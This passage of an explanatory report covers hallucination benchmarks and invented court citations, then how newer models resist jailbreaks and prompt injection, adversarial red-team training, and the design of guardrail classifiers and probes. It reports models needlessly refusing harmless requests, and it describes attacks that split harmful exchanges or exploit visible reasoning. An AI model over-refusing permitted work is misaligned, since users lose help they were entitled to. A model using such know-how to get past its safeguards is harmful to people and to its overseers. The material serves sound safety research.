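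Exact repetition was therefore uncommon for most models, but a wrong claim can mislead a later answer even if its reference doesn't reappear. Harder follow-up questions are another possible cause. The simulated user in the legal conversations was told to ask a specific question about precedents, cases or principles, and specific questions tend to require less familiar facts. Researchers could separate the two explanations by correcting the first answer before continuing the conversation. If the rate still rose, the questions would be the more likely cause.

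In coding, the hallucination rate fell as conversations went on. Users typically begin by asking for a whole program and then ask for help with one function or error, which gives the model fewer chances to invent things.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about real but little-known artworks and papers and others about invented ones. The models were more likely to abstain when the item was invented and more likely to hallucinate when it was real but obscure, possibly because the training data contained just enough about the real items to prompt a guess. Models readily accepted invented software packages, however, so their behavior depends heavily on how plausible the invention is and how the question is worded. Turning search on can help people who work with obscure material, since a page about a real item may exist even if the model learned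 little about it in training.

### When the user supplies the document

Other tests remove the search step and measure only whether a model stays faithful to a text it receives. Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, runs a well-known one. Each model is asked to summarize every article in a set that Vectara keeps private. A detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

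A model can have a low hallucination rate on this test and a high one on HalluHard, because summarizing is a much easier task. The model is given the article and needs no other facts. It doesn't have to find sources, choose between sources that disagree, attach a reference to each claim or answer follow-up questions about more obscure topics. It could do well by copying a few sentences. The test also doesn't check whether the article is true, or whether the summary leaves out the most important point.

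Grading errors can distort any automated test, but they matter more when hallucinations are rare. If a detector catches 90% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 3% of faithful ones, a model that is unfaithful in 2% of its summaries will have a measured rate of about 4.7%. Most of the flagged summaries will be faithful. The measured rate for a model that is unfaithful twice as often will be about 6.5%, which makes the difference between the two models look much smaller than it is.

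Supplying a document helps less when the answer isn't in it. In the document test described earlier, Llama 3.1 models of three sizes invented answers to between 27% and 50% of trick questions. So a user can expect better results when asking for a summary than when asking what a contract says about something it never mentions.

Google's FACTS benchmark covers more of the process by letting models use a search tool, and its results also show that search helps. However, Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google's own model leads the ranking. Google reduced the risk of bias by drawing on outside sources such as Wikipedia, keeping some of the questions private and accepting models from other companies. Hacks/Hackers still recommends that researchers with no ties to an AI company repeat the work.

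### Questions about the news

News is a useful test of grounding because a model can't have learned about yesterday's events in training. If it has a search tool and still gets the answer wrong, it usually searched badly or misread what it found.

*Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a test of this kind on six models with web search, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 150 multiple-choice questions from BBC News reports, 25 in each of six languages. Every question had five options, and the correct answer was a checkable detail such as a number, a place or a quotation. The researchers found that models searching online can struggle to retrieve the correct information.

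They also altered questions to include one false premise, such as the wrong person or date, and added an option for insufficient information. This tests whether a model detects that a question conflicts with the news reports. An ordinary user who misremembers a story doesn't offer that option, so the false premise may be harder to catch in everyday use. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the six models tested, and its own questions may have been easier for it than for the others.

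Many poor answers contain no hallucination. A report on Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, covered in TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, found that their answers tended to be incomplete, lacking in context or weakly sourced. An answer that reports a conviction but omits the pending appeal may mislead the reader even if every sentence is accurate. Tests that check claims one at a time, as HalluHard does, would not detect the omission. Audits of chatbots' news answers may therefore report much higher rates of problems than tests of factual accuracy, even if both are accurate.

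### Invented cases in court

The most visible harm from hallucination at work has been in the courts, where lawyers have filed documents that cite cases a chatbot made up. By June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving invented citations, up from roughly 200 a year earlier, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026). In one of them, the court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 over 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

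Being caught doesn't always stop lawyers from citing fake cases. Masnick describes a June 2026 example in *ai hallucinations*, a collection of posts on the news site Techdirt. After lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, were caught citing fake cases, they filed a corrected brief that contained more of them.

The eightfold rise in the tracker's total does not show that models invent citations more often. The total depends on how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, how often those filings contain an invented citation that nobody removes, and how often someone notices and reports it. It can grow quickly even while the rate of invented citations falls, as in this made-up example.

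| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Share of those noticed and recorded | 50% | 70% |
| New cases on the tracker | 200 | 1,400 |

In this example, the tracker's total rises from 200 to 1,600 even though each filing becomes half as likely to contain an invented citation. With other numbers, the same total would fit a rising rate, so the total can't show whether the rate is rising or falling. It is also cumulative, so it can't fall even if models improve. Judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for invented cases, which probably increases the share they find.

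The count also doesn't show which tools the lawyers used. Some may have used an old or free chatbot without search, so they wouldn't have benefited from better models. Lawyers also differ in how carefully they check a model's output. If they trust a model because it is usually right, they may check less and let more of its remaining errors reach the court.

On HalluHard's research questions, search cut the share of wrong or invented references to 6% or 7%, which suggests it should also reduce the number of invented court cases. Even at that rate, a lawyer would have to check every reference. If each of 20 citations in a brief had a 7% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 77% of briefs would contain at least one bad citation. The true share would be lower because errors tend to cluster, and many of the errors would be wrong details rather than invented sources.

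Search is less reliable at preventing a model from misstating what a real case says than from inventing a case. Misstatements are also harder to detect, because a clerk can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist but has to read the judgment to see that a brief misstates it. As search becomes standard, misstatements may make up a growing share of the errors in court filings, and a tracker of invented citations would miss most of them. To measure whether filings are becoming more accurate, researchers would need to draw a random sample each year, check every citation against its source and identify which filings lawyers had prepared with AI.

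## Do newer models resist jailbreaks better, and what makes the difference?

Some newer models resist jailbreaks far better than their predecessors, mainly because their developers trained them against attacks and built stronger guardrails around them. Greater general ability seems to help only a little. Giving a model more time to reason helps in some experiments and hurts in others. Skilled attackers with enough time still get through the best-defended systems.

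A new flagship model tends to be more capable, reason for longer and have had more safety training than the one it replaces, so a better jailbreak score doesn't show which of these changes made the difference. The most useful evidence comes from cases where one of them changed much more than the others.

### Abler models are only slightly harder to jailbreak

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) says he has so far seen no evidence that growing intelligence is the main reason for models' progress in resisting jailbreaks. Davies leads AISI's red team, which poses as attackers to find weaknesses in companies' models. He recalls that when he first worked on the problem, people expected that a very capable model might see through attempts to trick it.

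AISI published the data behind this view in December 2025, in a chart that plots models' resistance to attacks against their ability, measured by their scores on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. People had devised the attacks in a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan. AISI selected attacks covering several kinds of malicious request and averaged their success rates for each model.

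The relationship was weak, with an R² of 0.097. R² compares two ways of predicting a model's robustness. One ignores ability and predicts the average for every model, and the other uses the straight line that best fits the chart:

R² = 1 − (squared errors using the line) / (squared errors using the average)

Knowing a model's GPQA score therefore reduces the squared error of a prediction by less than 10%. An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Davies sees a positive trend in the same data, with more capable models tending to be "a bit better". The trend could also be due to chance. If the chart covered 20 models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong nearly one time in five.

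The chart can't isolate the effect of ability. Companies that build the most capable models often have the most money for safety work, which could produce a slight upward trend even if ability had no effect. GPQA measures only one kind of ability, and Davies calls it a flawed benchmark. The competition tested the security of agents, so the pattern might differ for chatbots. The vertical axis also shows an average over many attacks, which can hide one serious weakness.

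GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's most capable model when it came out in July 2026, but it resisted jailbreaks only about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this result from a test in which the models had no guardrails and attackers could adapt over several turns. OpenAI was still revising the test and treats the results as a rough indication.

OpenAI also tests how its models answer biology questions with the guardrails off. The questions come from real use, red-teaming and synthetic data, so not all of them are jailbreaks. "Dual use" questions have both legitimate and harmful applications. The table combines figures from the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra system cards, which agree for the models in both.

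| Percentage of questions | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk, safe answer | 90.0 | 96.1 | 95.8 | 94.3 | 99.8 |
| Dual use, safe answer | 92.1 | 95.5 | 92.6 | 91.1 | 97.0 |
| Harmless, not needlessly refused | 84.8 | 69.6 | 91.7 | 98.9 | 97.8 |

The models did not become steadily safer as they became more capable. GPT-5.4 gave safer answers than GPT-5.2 but refused twice as many harmless questions. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly less safe than GPT-5.5 but refused far fewer harmless questions. Both changes look partly like changes in how readily the models refuse, since a model that refuses more will look safer whatever its ability. Astra's improvement is different because it gave safer answers than any earlier model in the table while refusing only about 2% of harmless questions.

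Differences between companies are larger still. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of four leading models under identical conditions. The estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be jailbroken for far less. All four were leading models in mid-2026, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. AISI similarly concluded from its own tests that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them.

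### Larger models and stronger attackers

Comparing models of different sizes from one family removes many of the differences between companies. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) did this, mostly with tasks in which a model classified a text, for example as spam, while an attacker tried to make it choose the wrong label. Success is easy to score on such tasks, but they are quite different from a chatbot refusing a dangerous request.

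Without explicit safety training, the larger models were not consistently more robust to attacks. When the researchers trained the models on attacks, the larger ones needed fewer examples to improve, but each example took so much more computing power that their training used more overall.

Attackers also succeeded more often when they used more computing power, even against models that had trained on attacks. At the model sizes tested, extra computing power helped attackers more than defenders. The trends suggested that this might eventually reverse for larger models with adversarial training, but the study did not test models that large.

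The attacker's ability also matters. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tested more than 500 pairings in which one language model tried to jailbreak another. More capable models were better attackers, and the success rate dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Some of that drop may come from safety training, since more capable targets have often had more of it.

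If the pattern holds, a newer model is harder to jailbreak for an attacker whose methods don't improve. A person working without AI might find each generation more difficult than the last. But attackers can also use newer models, which offsets the gain in resistance. Davies has seen something similar in two years of testing, with his team developing more sophisticated attacks each time companies improved their safeguards. Such adaptation could also help explain why AISI found so little correlation between ability and robustness, because the people in its competition could adjust their attacks to each model.

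### More time to reason

A model that reasons before answering can compare a request with its safety rules. For example, it might detect that a prompt framed as fiction contains a request for the same dangerous details it would refuse to give if asked directly. OpenAI says in the GPT-6 Astra system card that reasoning helps its models follow its policies and resist attempts to get around them. This describes how the models should work, and it needs experimental support.

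In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much computing power the models spent on reasoning. They gave the models no extra training against the attacks, so the amount of reasoning was the main thing that varied. More reasoning generally made the models more robust, and in many cases the attack success rate fell towards zero, but extra reasoning did not help in some important cases.

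Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit in smaller, openly downloadable models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* But the earlier work assumed that attackers can't see the model's reasoning. When Wu, Xiang and colleagues dropped that assumption, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A longer chain of reasoning has more places where forbidden content can appear, even if the final answer is a refusal.

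The two sets of results are compatible because extra reasoning can make the final answer safer while making the full output riskier. A developer therefore gets more of the benefit by hiding the reasoning from users, although Wu and colleagues warn that attackers may still be able to extract the reasoning or exploit it when a model uses tools.

Reasoning also works together with safety training. AISI credits recent progress partly to training techniques such as Deliberative Alignment, an OpenAI method that teaches models to reason about safety rules before they answer. A model that has never learned the rules can't check a request against them, however long it reasons. Researchers could separate the two effects by testing one model at several levels of reasoning effort, before and after safety training. If more reasoning helped only after the training, its benefit would depend on what the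 model had learned.

### Training against an attacker that learns

The simplest way to train a model against jailbreaks is to collect the ones that people have found and reward the model for refusing them. This fixes old weaknesses but leaves the model unprepared for new ones. Adversarial training adds an automated attacker, which keeps looking for whatever still works:

1. The attacker, itself a language model, tries to make the target model misbehave.
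2. A grader decides which attempts succeeded.
3. Training rewards the attacker for its successes and the target for resisting.
4. The updated attacker tries again against the updated target.

In mathematical terms, let *S*(θ, φ) be the attack success rate when the target has parameters θ and the attacker has parameters φ. The developer is looking for

min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>φ</sub> *S*(θ, φ)

The inner part finds the most successful attacker for a given target, and the outer part finds the target whose most successful attacker does worst. No training run solves this exactly, so the developer approximates it by improving the two models in turn or together.

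The loop matters because the most successful attack changes as the target improves. Suppose an attacker has two methods, one that works 80% of the time and another that works 30%. Training on the first method cuts its success rate to 5%. A test that uses only that method would show a sixteenfold improvement, but the attacker can switch to the second method, so the attacker's best success rate has fallen only from 80% to 30%. Developers would need another round of training to deal with the second method, and by then the attacker may have found a third.

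OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker built this way. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a varied group of defending models, using as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. Because the defenders varied, GPT-Red could not succeed by learning the quirks of a single model. The defenders earned rewards for resisting an attack and for completing their original task. If they had been rewarded only for resisting, they could have avoided every attack by doing nothing useful.

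OpenAI has so far published detailed results for GPT-Red mainly on prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. In a copy of an earlier public challenge, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It could break nearly every model it was tested against, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6 Sol, and only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against that model. One family of attacks discovered by an earlier version of GPT-Red worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

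Results from GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that adversarial training mostly improves resistance to the kinds of attack used in the training. OpenAI trained the model intensively against prompt injection, and its resistance to prompt injection rose sharply, while its resistance to jailbreaks stayed about the same as GPT-5.5's. If general ability had caused the first improvement, it should have helped with jailbreaks too. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also gave the model some training against jailbreaks, and its jailbreak test was noisy.

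The cheaper GPT-5.6 models also resisted prompt injections better than GPT-5.4, an earlier full-size model. On an older set of injections hidden in search results and the output of other tools, GPT-5.4 resisted 69.7%. The smallest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, resisted 89.7%, the mid-range Terra 94.6%, and the flagship Sol 91.0%.

In adversarial training, the target model can learn only from attacks that the attacker finds, so a person with a new idea may still get through. Developers can test for this by reserving some attackers for evaluation only, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

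### How much GPT-6 Astra improved

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) credited new training techniques for the model's greater resistance to jailbreaks. The company tested that resistance with a fixed set of prompts and with attackers that could adapt, both on the model alone, without its production guardrails.

The fixed prompts cover biology, violence and cyberattacks. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each model resisted. It includes GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, cheaper models that OpenAI released later that month.

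| Attacks resisted (%) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cyberattacks | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

These gains are too large to be due to chance. OpenAI's 95% confidence intervals extend at most about five percentage points either side of the estimate, which implies roughly 400 prompts in each category.

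Some of the gap, however, comes from the choice of prompts, which were written to beat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 10.3% of these severe biology attacks, but it gave safe answers to 94.3% of the severe-risk questions in OpenAI's other biology test, which used a broader mixture of prompts.

*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review of the release, also objects that Astra came after the prompts, so OpenAI had been able to fix the particular weaknesses they exploited.

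OpenAI took half the prompts in each category from an attacker it had kept out of training, which partly answers this objection. Astra failed on 2.7% of the high-risk biology prompts overall, so even if all those failures were on the held-out attacker's half, it resisted 94.6% of that half. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% overall, so it resisted at most 11.6% of that half. Astra's advantage against the unfamiliar attacker was therefore at least 83 percentage points, which shows that its training taught it more than how to recognize one attacker's style.

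The same calculation is less informative for cyberattacks. Astra failed on 8.5% of those prompts, so it may have failed on as many as 17% of those from the held-out attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 59% overall, so its score on that half could be almost anything. Astra was also weakest at resisting cyberattack prompts, the category in which OpenAI rates its abilities as most dangerous. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting past the model within eight attempts, but would still have to get past its guardrails.

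The cheaper models help separate the effect of training from that of ability. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol and Luna had the same types of data and training as Astra. Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three, scored 60.8 on HealthBench Professional, a test of answering clinicians' questions, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It does slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on most of OpenAI's other health tests. Yet Luna resisted 73.8% of the high-risk biology attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8%. Two models with similar ability, at least in health, can therefore differ greatly in their resistance to the same prompts.

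The prompts in that comparison again favor the newer model. OpenAI also warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse more requests, including legitimate ones. That tendency could also explain why Luna scored higher than the more capable GPT-6 Sol on cyberattacks.

Within the GPT-6 family, Astra did best in every category. A more capable model may benefit more from the same kind of safety training, as the work on model size suggested. OpenAI may also have given Astra more of that training.

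### Attackers that can adapt

OpenAI's other jailbreak test uses automated attackers that adapt to each model, so it doesn't rely on prompts written for older models. OpenAI based these attackers on its internal red-teaming exercises and says they are quite different from the ones it used in training.

A model passes only if it withstands every attempt. To have a 90% chance of withstanding 100 independent attempts, it would need about a 99.9% chance of resisting each one. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.6 card that scores become less stable as the number of attempts grows, because the grader must also be right every time.

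Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, as did GPT-6 Sol and Luna. This is stronger evidence of a general improvement than the results on fixed prompts. But the critical review of the system card notes that Astra's worst-case score is still far from 100%, and concludes that a determined attacker will jailbreak the model. The attacker would still have to get past the monitoring around it.

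OpenAI and outside testers also attacked Astra with those protections in place. Earlier jailbreaks for cyberattacks no longer produced working results on a benchmark of hacking tasks. But OpenAI's automated search for new methods found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help exploit software flaws, and the company took steps to block them. One part of this search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, and the attackers could read Astra's reasoning and the internal rules of its safeguards.

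Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria. A qualifying jailbreak had to get the model to give help that OpenAI meant to block, and the model still had to be able to do the task well. The companies may therefore have found jailbreaks with narrower or less useful effects. Their failure is still meaningful evidence that the safeguards are hard to bypass, because they had more information than an ordinary attacker, including feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. However, the result covers only the testing period, and attackers can keep trying after it ends.

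SecureBio, an organization that works on preventing biological threats, tested whether the protected system refused the right requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also blocked or refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra resisted prompt injection much better than earlier models in both OpenAI's own tests and outside tests by Gray Swan. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Gray Swan measured the effect of persistence, using 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. That chance was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

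### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's best-known evidence of progress is how long its experts take to break a system. It tested two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, looking for a universal jailbreak that would get each system to answer requests about biological misuse. It found one for each, after 10 minutes of expert work on the earlier system and more than 7 hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

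This increase can't be credited to a better model alone, because AISI attacked complete systems and several companies had added protections in the meantime. These included new safety training, classifiers that monitor conversations as they happen, and more work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. AISI took seven hours to defeat whichever of these protections the later system had, and might have jailbroken the same model much sooner if its guardrails had been weaker.

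The earlier system also had a vulnerability that was already public, and the expert spent the 10 minutes finding and applying it. The later system required the expert to develop a new attack. Fixing the public flaw in the earlier system might have narrowed the gap between the two times considerably.

AISI did not name the systems, so it may have compared models from two companies rather than an older and a newer model from the same company. Davies reports that the latest models from different companies can take anywhere from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak, so differences between companies could account for a good part of the increase.

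Davies, who calls the time needed to jailbreak a model a "pretty rough metric", attributes the progress to targeted investment. His clearest evidence is a single model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Its developer had concentrated on protecting against biological misuse, and the model's ability can't explain the difference because it was the same in both cases. To measure how much of the progress came from the model and how much from its guardrails, the same experts would have to attack both generations with the guardrails off and then on.

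Reports from 2026 suggest that expert attacks on leading systems still take hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that Davies's team broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The earlier seven-hour result concerned biology, and AISI had often found other subjects much easier to unlock, so six hours for hacking may be an improvement rather than a decline. The article doesn't give enough detail to tell whether the jailbreak was universal or how many people worked on it.

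OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6, could also be jailbroken. According to the security company Penligent, the model's system card states that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks and appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. It reproduced AISI's attacks and took steps to block them, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

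## How do guardrails work, and how much protection do they add?

Guardrails can stop most of the jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training. In one Anthropic test, they cut the success rate of a large set of jailbreaks on the same model from 86% to 4.4%. The protection a guardrail adds depends on the share it catches of the attacks the model would otherwise have answered, which can be very different from the share it catches of all attacks.

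### One request from start to finish

Suppose someone asks a guarded chatbot for help making a chemical weapon. An input classifier scores the request first, and if the score is too high, the system blocks it before the model writes anything. If the request passes, the model may still refuse because of its safety training. If the model starts to answer, an output classifier checks the text as it appears and can stop it mid-sentence.

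The simplest systems then show a fixed refusal. Others hand the conversation to a weaker model, which has less knowledge that could cause harm but can still help users whose harmless requests triggered the classifier. The company can later review accounts that repeatedly trigger its classifiers, ban some, and use their attempts to improve the system. For its 2026 model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic combines classifiers with safety training, limits on who gets access, and monitoring after the fact.

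*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sorts guardrails by when they act. Checking the request is usually fastest, and it avoids generating an answer that the system would block anyway. Checking the answer takes longer, but it can catch a jailbreak that disguises the request, because the jailbreak still has to produce harmful text to be of any use. A third type monitors the model's internal calculations as they happen, so it requires access to them.

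Guardrail methods range from keyword lists to full language models. Keyword lists use little computing power and are easy to inspect, but they miss wording that isn't on the list. Language models handle new wording better and can generate explanations for their decisions, but they use more computing power. Some guardrails also check the whole conversation, because a series of messages can add up to a forbidden request even if each message looks harmless.

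### Building a classifier from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built a guardrail against universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Work on the classifier began with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the system should allow and block. The chemical weapons version allows explanations of high-school chemistry but blocks explanations of how to obtain restricted chemicals. The rules about allowed content are meant to keep the classifier from blocking everything on the subject.

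Sharma and colleagues then used a language model to turn the rules into training examples. They chose a model without safety training so that it would write harmful examples as well as harmless ones. It wrote requests in every category and answers to them, and another model filtered out accidental refusals. Software created more examples by translating the existing ones, rephrasing them, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. An automated attacker added more, and contractors supplied ordinary harmless requests. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for people to collect them.

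Sharma and colleagues used these examples to fine-tune two language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads a complete request, but the output classifier has to judge an answer that the model is still writing. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the full answer will turn out to be harmful. For an answer of *T* tokens, training minimizes

loss = λ × *L*<sub>next</sub> + Σ<sub>*t*=1…*T*</sub> BCE(*y*, *p<sub>t</sub>*)

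- *y* is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is not.
- *p<sub>t</sub>* is the classifier's estimate after *t* tokens.
- BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from *y*.
- *L*<sub>next</sub> is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. It helps keep the classifier from fitting its examples too closely, and λ sets its weight.

At the start of training, *p<sub>t</sub>* is the estimate at that token alone. It gradually becomes the highest estimate so far. This matches how the guardrail works in use, where a single estimate above the threshold stops the answer.

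The last step is to choose that threshold. A lower one catches more attacks but blocks more harmless requests, so a catch rate means little without the matching false positive rate. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. One limit was that the refusal rate on the longer conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, could rise by at most half a percentage point.

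### Testing the first version

Anthropic's research summary *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time against the same model with classifiers. Since only the guardrail changed, it accounts for the whole difference. It missed about 5% of the attacks that worked on the model alone (4.4 ÷ 86).

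The 86% is not a typical failure rate for Claude, because Anthropic included many of the most effective known attacks, and Sharma and colleagues dropped prompts that failed even against a model without safety training. The prompts were also fixed in advance, so the test doesn't measure how well the classifiers would stop an attacker who adapts to them.

In a sample of 5,000 conversations from real Claude traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a rise small enough to be due to chance. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

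In a second comparison, Sharma and colleagues added one layer of protection at a time. They used a random sample of prompts that people had written to attack an earlier prototype.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

Most of these prompts failed even against an unprotected model, probably because the attackers had changed the questions so much to avoid the safeguards that the answers were no longer useful. The ratios are therefore more informative than the percentages. Safety training stopped an eighth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The input classifier stopped six-sevenths of the rest, and the output classifier three-quarters of those that remained.

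This comparison probably understates the value of safety training. The attackers faced a model that already had it, so they had little reason to submit prompts that the training would easily stop. The comparison also doesn't cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which developers have trained much harder against jailbreaks.

The prompts came from a two-month competition in which Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that would get answers to a set of ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively participated, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of the 113 reports contained a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions, even when answers needed only half the detail an unprotected model would give. When answers had to be as detailed as the unprotected model's, the most successful participant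 got six across all their reports.

Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success helps an attacker much less in a long project. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. This calculation is simplified, because a real attacker could retry failed steps or look up some answers elsewhere.

The prototype was far too strict for a product because it would have refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic. The competition had no comparison group attacking the model without classifiers, so the hours measure the strength of the whole system rather than the classifiers alone. One report seemed to succeed at first, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged the answer.

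Anthropic then invited the public to spend a week in February 2025 trying to get a system with Constitutional Classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

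The challenge was easier than jailbreaking a real product for two reasons. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, which someone planning an attack would find hard to judge. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a product it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses as they appeared. But the outcome shows that even when testers have found no universal jailbreak, a larger group can find one within days.

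### A cheap check before an expensive one

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that followed. Further testing of the first design had revealed attacks in which the request and the answer each looked harmless when checked separately. These attacks often also made the model less useful. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%.

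The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Running one on all traffic took 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, so Cunningham and colleagues added a lighter first check. In their first version, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one that needed three times as much compute. Together they used about 43% of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything (1/3 + 10%). Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable, because a harmless exchange that it flags gets a second check instead of a refusal.

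The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's own internal activations. These are the numbers that the model calculates while it writes:

probability of harm = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a learned constant and σ is the logistic function. Since the model has to calculate the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. On a model with 27 billion parameters, it would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The system averages the probe's results over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. When the average is high enough, an exchange classifier reads the conversation, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

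According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage checks for a sensitive topic, such as biology, rather than for signs of a jailbreak.

The table compares Anthropic's designs. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Serious jailbreaks found | Messages from attackers | Serious jailbreaks per million messages | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
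|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final design clearly saves money. Anthropic estimates that it would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The gain in security is less certain, because attackers found so few serious jailbreaks. If the final design were no harder to break than the first, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven.

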